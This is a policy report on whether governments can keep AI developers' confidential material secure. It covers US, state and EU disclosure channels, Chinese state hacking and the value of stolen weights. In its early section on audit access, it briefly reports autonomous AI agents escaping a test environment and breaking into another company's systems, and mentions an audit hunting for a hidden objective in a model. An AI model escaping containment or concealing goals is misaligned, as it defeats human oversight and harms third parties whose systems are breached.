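# Can Governments Keep AI Developers' Secrets? Leaks from Agencies and Chinese State Espionage

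## What is the worry about giving AI secrets to government?

AI developers give government bodies unpublished information, including models not yet on sale, safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of weaknesses that an attacker could use. Some proposals would add complete copies of the models. Officials want this material to test the most capable systems, supervise the companies that train them (usually called frontier developers) and investigate when something goes wrong. "Regulator" here means any of these government bodies, although some only run tests and cannot punish anyone.

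The worry is that a regulator may not be able to protect the secrets that AI developers give it. Once an agency has a copy of a secret, thieves have a second place to steal it from, and a second set of employees can lose it, sell it or publish it by mistake.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the "concentration of possibly sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems" creates a potential risk that malicious actors will target those systems. The July briefing for members of Congress covers Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for agencies to examine new models before wide release. It gives the risk one sentence and no estimate of its size, just after saying that pooled threat information could help the operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. Concentration matters because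 a store that holds several companies' secrets is a better target than any one company's files, since one break-in yields all of them. This is called aggregation risk.

### Why regulators ask for private information

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, for the most capable systems, governments cannot avoid the problem by relying on what companies publish. Many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, they say, and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They say an examiner may need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, and versions of a model with the safeguards removed, which show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. They mostly have private auditors in mind, but a government examiner with the same questions would need the same material.

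There is some direct evidence that access matters. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with access to the model's inner workings and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. The paper also describes an inquiry whose terms were set by the company under investigation. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

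According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test their models, how they monitor emerging risks and how well their precautions work.

Some of companies' reasons for withholding information are legitimate. Goyal and colleagues point out that a determined user who can only send questions to a model can still infer some of its characteristics, extract pieces of its training data or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more access, concede that deeper access could expose valuable assets to "leaks, theft, or sabotage".

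The disagreement is less about whether to share than about whether the recipient can be trusted. Meserole (2026), testifying for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, spoke of the need for "trusted and credible channels" from industry to policymakers and the public. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to tell the authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but subject to "adequate confidentiality and security measures". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks for information sharing, because words like "may" and "aim to" commit it to very little. A regulator's poor record of keeping secrets makes such confidentiality conditions easier to justify, which harms oversight even if nothing is stolen.

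How much risk an agency adds by holding a developer's secret depends on how secure both of them are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance of losing a particular secret in a given year, that an agency has a 5% chance, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, so the agency adds 4.5 percentage points. If the developer's chance were 80%, the same agency would add only one point. The added risk can therefore be small either because the agency is careful or because the developer is likely to lose the secret anyway.

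This sum leaves out aggregation risk, which pushes the agency's figure up as more companies contribute. It also leaves out the secrets that government testers create themselves. If they discover a new way to make a model help with a cyberattack, their notes may be the only written account of it.

### The basic terms

A trained AI model consists largely of its model weights, which Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send questions and receive answers. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware without the developer, alter it and remove its safeguards. Other things a regulator might hold, such as test reports, describe a model but don't allow anyone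 to run it.

Confidential business information is commercial, financial or technical information that a company keeps private and gives to government on the understanding that it will stay private. Examples include training methods and unannounced release dates. A leak of this information mainly harms the company. A description of an unrepaired weakness in a model is a different sort of secret, because a leak could harm the model's users or the victims of an attack.

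OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) gives the US government's standard definition of exfiltration, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". An intruder can get into a network without exfiltrating anything, and public statements about breaches often establish that someone got in long before they establish that data was taken. A thief who copies a digital file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

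Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attributing an attack to a machine, to a person at a keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. An investigator may have a good answer for one of these and a poor one for another. Lin writes that all three involve some factual doubt, and that naming the responsible party also raises legal, policy and political questions. Investigators share no standard method or scale of confidence. When a security firm and an intelligence agency both say that a group is "linked to China", they may be relying on quite different evidence.

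Finally, the US government sorts its own information and computers into categories. Officials classify information when its disclosure could damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. Everything else is unclassified, but not necessarily public. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* covers controlled unclassified information, which agencies must still protect.

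A national security system is a computer system that the government uses for intelligence, military or classified work, under stricter rules than an ordinary civilian network. Executive Order 14409 gives separate instructions for national security systems, the Defense Department and civilian agencies. A trade secret does not become classified merely by being valuable, so an agency may store a company's most valuable technical information on an ordinary civilian network.

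### Four ways of losing a secret

A government can lose secrets in four ways, and the defences against each are different. People tend to picture only one of them, a foreign hacker.

- Theft by a foreign state. An intelligence service or a military unit breaks in, or pays someone else to. Such thieves are often patient, and they usually have no wish to publish what they take, so the loss can stay hidden for years.
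- Theft by other outsiders. These include ransomware gangs, who steal or lock up data and demand payment, along with other criminals, politically motivated hackers and unscrupulous competitors. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its annual threat assessment, judged that such groups are becoming more aggressive and that ransomware gangs are moving to faster, high-volume attacks. They may sell or publish what they get.
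- Misuse or error by insiders. An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access. One may pass a document to a journalist or a rival; another may simply send it to the wrong address. Nobody has to break in.
- Lawful or accidental publication. A disclosure law, a court or a legislature may oblige an agency to release a document, or an official may post a file with the sensitive passages still legible. There is no thief at all in this case, and sometimes no wrongdoing.

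An agency can protect secrets well against one kind of disclosure and poorly against another, so a single verdict on whether "the government" can keep secrets is not very useful. For example, encryption does little to stop an official who holds the key from leaking secrets, and background checks do nothing to stop a court from ordering their release.

Some cases involve both theft by a foreign state and misuse by an insider. According to the same threat assessment, North Korea places IT workers with falsified credentials in unwitting companies, and its growing use of human insiders threatens even targets with stronger defences.

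### Safe from whom?

"Safe" is also ambiguous. It can mean that information stays secret from a company's rivals, from the public or from a foreign intelligence service, and these are different standards.

AI developers keep secrets from rivals for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that when several AI companies use the same auditor, they may worry that what the auditor learns at one will reach another. A government testing centre that sees every leading developer's unreleased models raises the same worry, as does any official who later takes a job with one of those developers.

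Secrecy from the public is more contested, because the public sometimes has a good claim to know. As a compromise, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish high-level summaries and pass the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. It acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal practices that make them look bad. A company that asks for confidentiality may be protecting a real secret or only its reputation, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

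Keeping a secret from a capable foreign intelligence service is far harder than keeping it from anyone else. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting model weights from the strongest attackers among its most difficult problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites earlier research for the claim that security against the most capable states could take many years to build. It also describes confining a model's weights to a small number of physical locations. Giving a regulator a copy works directly against that approach because it adds another location.

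Files can be safe by some of these standards and not by others. A foreign service could read an agency's files for years without anything reaching the newspapers or a competitor, and the files would still be safe by the first two standards. A document that a court orders released may badly embarrass a company but teach a spy nothing. If an agency's assurance that it protects confidential information rests on penalties for officials who disclose trade secrets, it applies to rivals and the public but offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service, whose officers US penalties are unlikely to reach.

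### Why China is the state most discussed

Several states spy on American networks. The threat assessment names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside the People's Republic of China (PRC), but it calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks. It also describes China as the most capable competitor to the United States in AI, aiming to displace it as the leader by 2030. China therefore has both the ability to steal AI secrets and an unusually strong motive to do so.

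In a White House memo mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), American officials accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil and copy American models. Distilling a model means training another one on its answers, which requires no break-in or leak from an agency. This limits how much blame a regulator could deserve if Chinese models catch up.

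Accounts of Chinese cyber espionage repeatedly name two institutions, the civilian Ministry of State Security and China's military, the People's Liberation Army. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) calls the ministry the country's premier spy agency. The military treats operations in cyberspace as part of information warfare, and in 2022 the commission placed the military's Strategic Support Force at the forefront of that work. The military has since broken up that force, so older descriptions of who does what within it are out of date. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) regards the breakup as the end of a failed experiment in putting cyber, space and information warfare under one command.

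Contractors, rather than officials, do much of the hacking. Kozy (2022), testifying to the same commission, used two US indictments to show how broad contractors' operations for the ministry had been. In August 2025 the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, joined agencies from twelve other countries in linking state-sponsored intrusions to several China-based companies. It named three of these companies as suppliers of cyber products and services to both the ministry and the army.

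Charges that the US Justice Department announced in March 2025 give the most detailed picture of how this market works. Prosecutors allege that China's Ministry of State Security and its Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, sometimes paid private hackers to target a particular victim. More often, they allege, the hackers broke in wherever they could and looked for a buyer afterwards. One company, i-Soon, allegedly sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, and allegedly charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The department said that the defendants remained at large.

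If the allegations are right, the use of contractors makes thefts harder to attribute, because it hid the government's role and because a hacker who stole information hoping to find a buyer may have had no instructions from anyone. Stolen information also may not stay with the state whose hackers took it. Prosecutors say that much of it did not interest the Chinese government and that the hackers sold it to other buyers.

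## What do AI developers hand over, and to whom?

Developers mostly give governments temporary access to models and written reports about them. Unreleased models are the most valuable thing they share, and US agencies get access to them through arrangements that developers may legally refuse. The law mostly requires developers to hand over documents. No federal scheme now in force requires them to hand over a copy of their weights, although one bill in Congress would let a department demand it.

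### The reporting duty that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first federal attempt to make AI developers report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, or if they owned very large computing clusters. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The industry did not object loudly. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was confident that the company's practices would align with the order's principles, according to City A.M.'s *US will force Big Tech firms to disclose AI safety strategies*.

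In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a rule to turn this duty into a routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a model and, for a cluster, a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second with fast links between its machines. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. They would cover:

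- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and digital security guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things;
- other matters bearing on the model's safety and reliability.

The bureau asked where companies kept their model weights and how they defended them. It did not ask for the weights themselves or for access to a model. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds, so a full set of answers would have given one office a description of the defences of nearly every leading US developer.

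That file was never created. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau did not finalise the rule. However, the bureau had already run a pilot survey of developers in 2024, and rescinding the order would not have erased their answers.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

A voluntary channel for giving the government access to AI models has outlasted the compulsory one. It runs through the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the centre in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's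 directions. The original agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for the public to see how the testing went.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, including some models that were still unreleased. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the new agreements later disappeared from the department's website.

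"Access" can include much more than a login. In September 2025 Anthropic described what it had given the US centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could attack its safeguards. The testers received versions of the system ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected, details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the scores that Anthropic's filters assigned to their attempts. Anthropic did not describe handing over weights, but the testers ended up with a good deal of written material, both Anthropic's and their own, on how the protections might fail.

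CAISSI is small and its place in government is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI has no permanent leader. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director.

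Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The critics quoted mainly fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. The arrangement also matters for secrecy, because a company that agreed to share a model with a technical centre may not have expected White House staff to see the results. Informal reporting is also less likely than formal reporting to come with written rules about who may read what.

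The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), from June, asks about reports that someone told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Publishing less reduces the chance of releasing a company's secret by mistake, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the government gains from its access.

Governments may also share models and findings with each other. When the British and American institutes became partners, they agreed to test models jointly and to "share model access", according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. US officials have since reportedly asked developers to let them test new models before the UK institute does. That request would not reduce the number of governments that see an unreleased model.

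### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It is narrower than Biden's order because it concerns models' cyber capabilities rather than their safety in general, but it goes further by inviting developers to let agencies examine the models themselves. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps.

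1. Benchmarking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. Designation. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.
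3. Access. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. Choice of partners. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. Government testers could therefore have the model before any other outsider and well before customers.

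Section 3(b)(ii) of the order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual-property protection, use and nondisclosure. The list of topics is quite good, covering hackers, disloyal staff and officials who might use the material for other purposes, but the order defines none of the terms. It does not specify what kind of network may hold a model, how many people may use it, when the agencies must delete what they have kept, or how soon they must tell a developer about a breach. It also creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer seeking a remedy for a leak would have to find one in a separate agreement or in other law.

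Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, told clients that the details of these protections had yet to be negotiated and advised them to scrutinise the terms before opting in. It also pointed out that foreign governments may not like their countries' developers submitting models to an American signals intelligence agency.

The order also does not define "access." The text permits an agency either to send questions to a model running on the developer's own servers or to receive a copy of the weights, and these arrangements have very different implications for secrecy.

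The order does not name CAISI, but it requires the lead agencies to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through the centre's parent institute. The federal government therefore has two routes for examining unreleased models, one built on Commerce's existing agreements and the other led by national security agencies. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

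The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments, noting that these centres already have secure facilities and staff. This might well improve the judgements, but it would also add another organisation, with its own employees and networks, to those that handle the material.

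The requirement to consult is now a weaker check than it was in June. In November, the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, was set to temporarily lead the White House cyber office too, while the nominee for national cyber director sought Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). While he holds both jobs, the first person the NSA director must consult is a fellow intelligence official.

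Besides model access, the order sets up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators work with the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. Participation is voluntary here too. The clearinghouse will hold details of flaws that nobody has yet fixed, and Ropes & Gray warned that litigants might later subpoena this data. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, so it is unclear who will pay to run and protect it. Developers also tell the government about individual discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 with weaknesses in cryptography.

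### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to write the rules for voluntary access. On August 3 the White House said they had finished on time but would not say what the rules contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it showed the framework to companies at a private meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the document and that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

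Nearly everything the public knows about the contents comes from people who were briefed on that meeting and then spoke to journalists. These sources may well have worked for companies, so it would be unfair to blame the agencies in particular. But the leak shows how quickly a confidential document gets out once a dozen organisations have an interest in it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers only models that are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, and that have state-of-the-art capabilities posing national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the rules would limit which employees could use a model. The models "would be stored in high-security environments", with detailed logs of who used them. Various officials would take part in the review, and no single agency would run it.

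These precautions are sensible, since limits on staff access and good logs address the risk from insiders, and a high-security environment should make foreign hacking harder. But the word "stored" is troubling because it suggests that copies of models might sit on government machines, although it could also describe a sealed-off system run by the developer or a cloud company. Without the document, nobody outside the process can tell which it is, or therefore whether the scheme creates a second place from which to steal the weights. Spreading the review among several bodies may also make it harder to say who is responsible if something goes missing.

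Excluding open models makes sense for secrecy, since a model's weights are no longer secret once its developer publishes them. The scheme therefore collects the models that developers most want to keep private.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That limits the damage from a leak, because the public will soon be able to use the model anyway, though not obtain its weights. The America First Policy Institute instead argues that developers should have to disclose any system that reaches the classified threshold, whatever its stage of development. Officials would then learn of dangerous capabilities sooner, including in models that a company uses only internally, but they would also hold information about the company's research for longer before it became public.

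Some critics think the rules themselves should be public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," in a post quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials have a fair reason to classify the benchmarks, because attackers might learn from them which capabilities the government fears most. That reason is much weaker for the storage rules, because an agency can publish the standard to which it protects a model without revealing passwords or floor plans. Publishing the standard would also give companies that have not yet joined something to judge the agency by.

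### Can a developer refuse?

On paper, developers can choose whether to give the government access when it asks. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The designation is not voluntary, however, because the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer joins the scheme (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the benchmark is one "you can't see or contest".

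Events in June made that choice look less voluntary. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the government issued a directive to Anthropic ten days after the White House published the order and three days after the company launched its Fable 5 model. Part of the background was a disagreement about whether a flaw in the model's safeguards could help adversaries. The directive came from the Commerce Department, and Anthropic responded by revoking access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited its next release after the administration asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

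*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, adds that officials approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models one partner at a time. It also reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk.

Neither episode forced a developer to give the government a model to keep, but both show that the government can delay a product in other ways, which gives companies a strong reason to cooperate. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework provides for "agreed-upon security terms", but the government has the stronger bargaining position, and a company that wants its favor may accept weaker safeguards than it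 would demand from a commercial partner.

An agency that tests a developer's model may also use the model in its own work and advise the developer on security, learning private information in each role. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. It also directs several of them to work with developers on the security of data centres, which the Congressional Research Service says could include sharing information and joint testing.

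### Demands that a company cannot refuse

Investigators decide which documents they want, and a company that receives a subpoena must hand them over or persuade the agency or a court to narrow the demand.

The main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC needed no new AI law for this because it already had the power to examine unfair or deceptive practices.

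The commission does not need a working copy of a model to decide whether a company misled its customers, and nobody has reported that it asked for one. But internal records can be more sensitive than a report written for a regulator, from which the company can leave out technical detail that the reader does not need. A company answering a subpoena hands over what its employees wrote to one another at the time, which might include a step-by-step account of how a safeguard failed. It also has no say in how secure the agency's computers are, whereas it can make security a condition of taking part in the voluntary schemes.

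### Reports under state and European law

Other governments compel reports on a schedule, and for the most part they ask for descriptions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must publish a report when they release a new model. Two kinds of information go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose usual work is responding to fires and earthquakes:

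- Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- Summaries of the larger developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The quarterly summaries are probably the more sensitive, since they may cover models the company has not announced. But they are only summaries, and the law does not let the office take a model away and test it. The law counts theft of model weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty under this provision to report it.

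Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A Californian company could then have to send written accounts of a serious incident to both California and New York, on different timetables and to agencies with quite different experience.

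The European Union requires developers to disclose more. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including details of the model's architecture, training and test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must report serious incidents without undue delay.

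A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Developers need not sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. The office receives these documents unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, while the public gets summaries at most. Deadlines for a first report on an incident depend on the harm:

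- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health.

EU regulators would therefore learn of a theft of model weights that California officials might never hear about under their state's law. Such a report would be useful to a regulator but also sensitive, since it might describe a weakness in the company's security that had not yet been fixed.

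If documents do not show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Under the Act's timetable, its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. The power to evaluate models is the strongest power to examine a frontier model among the laws described here, but the weights stay with the developer when the examination is done through the developer's interface.

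### The bill that could put weights in federal hands

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go furthest. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before deploying those models. A company that didn't comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

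A developer would have to hand over whatever the department needed for the programme, if asked. The bill's examples include the system's underlying code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its architecture and training. A recipient could use these to study how the developer made the model and perhaps to build a successor.

The bill lets the department ask for companies' models but does not require it to collect them all. Officials could test a model on the developer's premises and take nothing away. But the bill does not require them to prefer that, and testers who want to look inside a model have a reason to ask for a copy. If they did so routinely, the department would hold the weights of every leading American model, a collection no US agency is known to have today.

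The bill went to a Senate committee and has not become law, and neither have several other proposals. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of some models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would outline security testing for frontier models. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in 2026, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

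The FRONTIER Act differs from the executive order on who should hold the material. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that civilians should govern AI. Civilian agencies are more accountable to the public and the courts, but national security agencies work under stricter rules for protecting information. Congress may have to decide whether accountability or protecting information matters more, or have one body make the rules and another hold the models.

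### The channels compared

| Channel | Recipient | Material | Form | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | Commerce Department | Training plans, red-team results, security measures, who holds the weights | Written answers, quarterly under the proposal | Yes, until the order's repeal in January 2025; the rule never took effect |
| Commerce testing agreements | CAISSI | Models before and after release, documents on safeguards | Access for testers, plus their own findings | No |
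| Executive Order 14409, model access | NSA and other agencies | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities | Access for up to 30 days; whether copies change hands is not public | No, though refusing may be costly |
| Executive Order 14409, clearinghouse | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Software flaws and repairs | Shared technical reports | No |
| UK testing | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, documents on safeguards | Access for testers, plus their own findings | No |
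| 2026 subpoenas | Federal Trade Commission | Records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy | Copies of internal documents, testimony | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents, risks from internal use | Written reports and summaries | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents | Written reports | Yes, from January 2027 |
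| EU AI Act and code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | Safety frameworks, model reports, technical documentation, incidents | Unredacted documents; access to the model or source code in an evaluation | Yes, though signing the code is optional |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Energy Department | Code, training data, weights, details of architecture | Whatever the department requests, possibly full copies | Would be, if enacted |

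## What would a thief gain from each kind of information?

The harm from a theft depends on whether the owner can repair the loss, who could use the information, and how quickly it goes out of date. For example, a company can change a stolen password but can't recall a copied model. The kinds of information below are ordered roughly from most to least harmful if stolen, although an unusually detailed document could rank higher than others of its kind.

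| Information | Who could use it | When it goes stale | Can the owner repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States and companies with enough chips; anyone, if the thief publishes them | The lead fades within months, but the model keeps working | No |
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Intelligence services and criminals | When users repair or replace the affected systems, which can take years | For the future, but not for data already taken |
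| Training methods and code | Rival developers | When rivals work out the same methods | No |
| Descriptions of a developer's security | Hackers who want the weights or methods | When the developer changes its defences | Mostly, if it learns of the theft |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Foreign governments and rivals; attackers, if the results include working methods | Scores, soon after release; methods, once the developer blocks them | Only the methods |
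| Incident reports | Attackers, rivals and people suing the company | When the developer fixes the cause | Mostly, apart from embarrassment |
| Compute and business plans | Rivals and investors | When the company announces or changes them | Sometimes |

### Models and training methods

Model weights are the finished product, so a thief who takes them gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Toner (2026), who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, calls models the companies' "crown jewels" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so copying it out of a network is difficult but possible.

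The thief's lead over other developers would not last long. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. If that still holds, a stolen copy of a brand-new American model would put a Chinese developer roughly half a year ahead of what it could build itself. But the stolen model would still be just as capable of helping with a cyberattack after a better one came out, and its original developer could not switch it off.

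Weights are especially valuable to a country that is short of chips. Just Security cites an estimate from October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. A country that steals a model doesn't need the computing power to train it, though it still needs chips to run it for large numbers of users.

Training methods are easier to steal than weights because they are much smaller. Toner says that a valuable method may fit in a few sentences of an internal document or message, perhaps only one, and that researchers often take such methods with them when they change jobs. An official could remember one after a single reading, so limits on copying large files would not help. Training methods are less valuable to a thief than weights because turning them into a model takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and because rivals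 often discover the same methods themselves.

Code can reveal a company's defences as well as its methods. Lohn points out that the Anthropic code that leaked in spring 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. Anyone who read the routine could start working on a way around it.

### Vulnerabilities, defences and test results

Undisclosed vulnerabilities rank above training methods because their theft can harm people who have never dealt with an AI company. The worst vulnerabilities could cause more immediate damage than a stolen model, but most eventually stop being useful to a thief.

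Software flaws can take a long time to fix. Lohn says that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which makes the companies more tempting targets. Even once a fix is available, users may be slow to install it because some systems are hard to shut down and updates sometimes crash computers. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was. A flaw in a model's own safeguards should stop being useful to a thief sooner if the model runs only on the developer's servers, since the developer can fix it for every customer at once.

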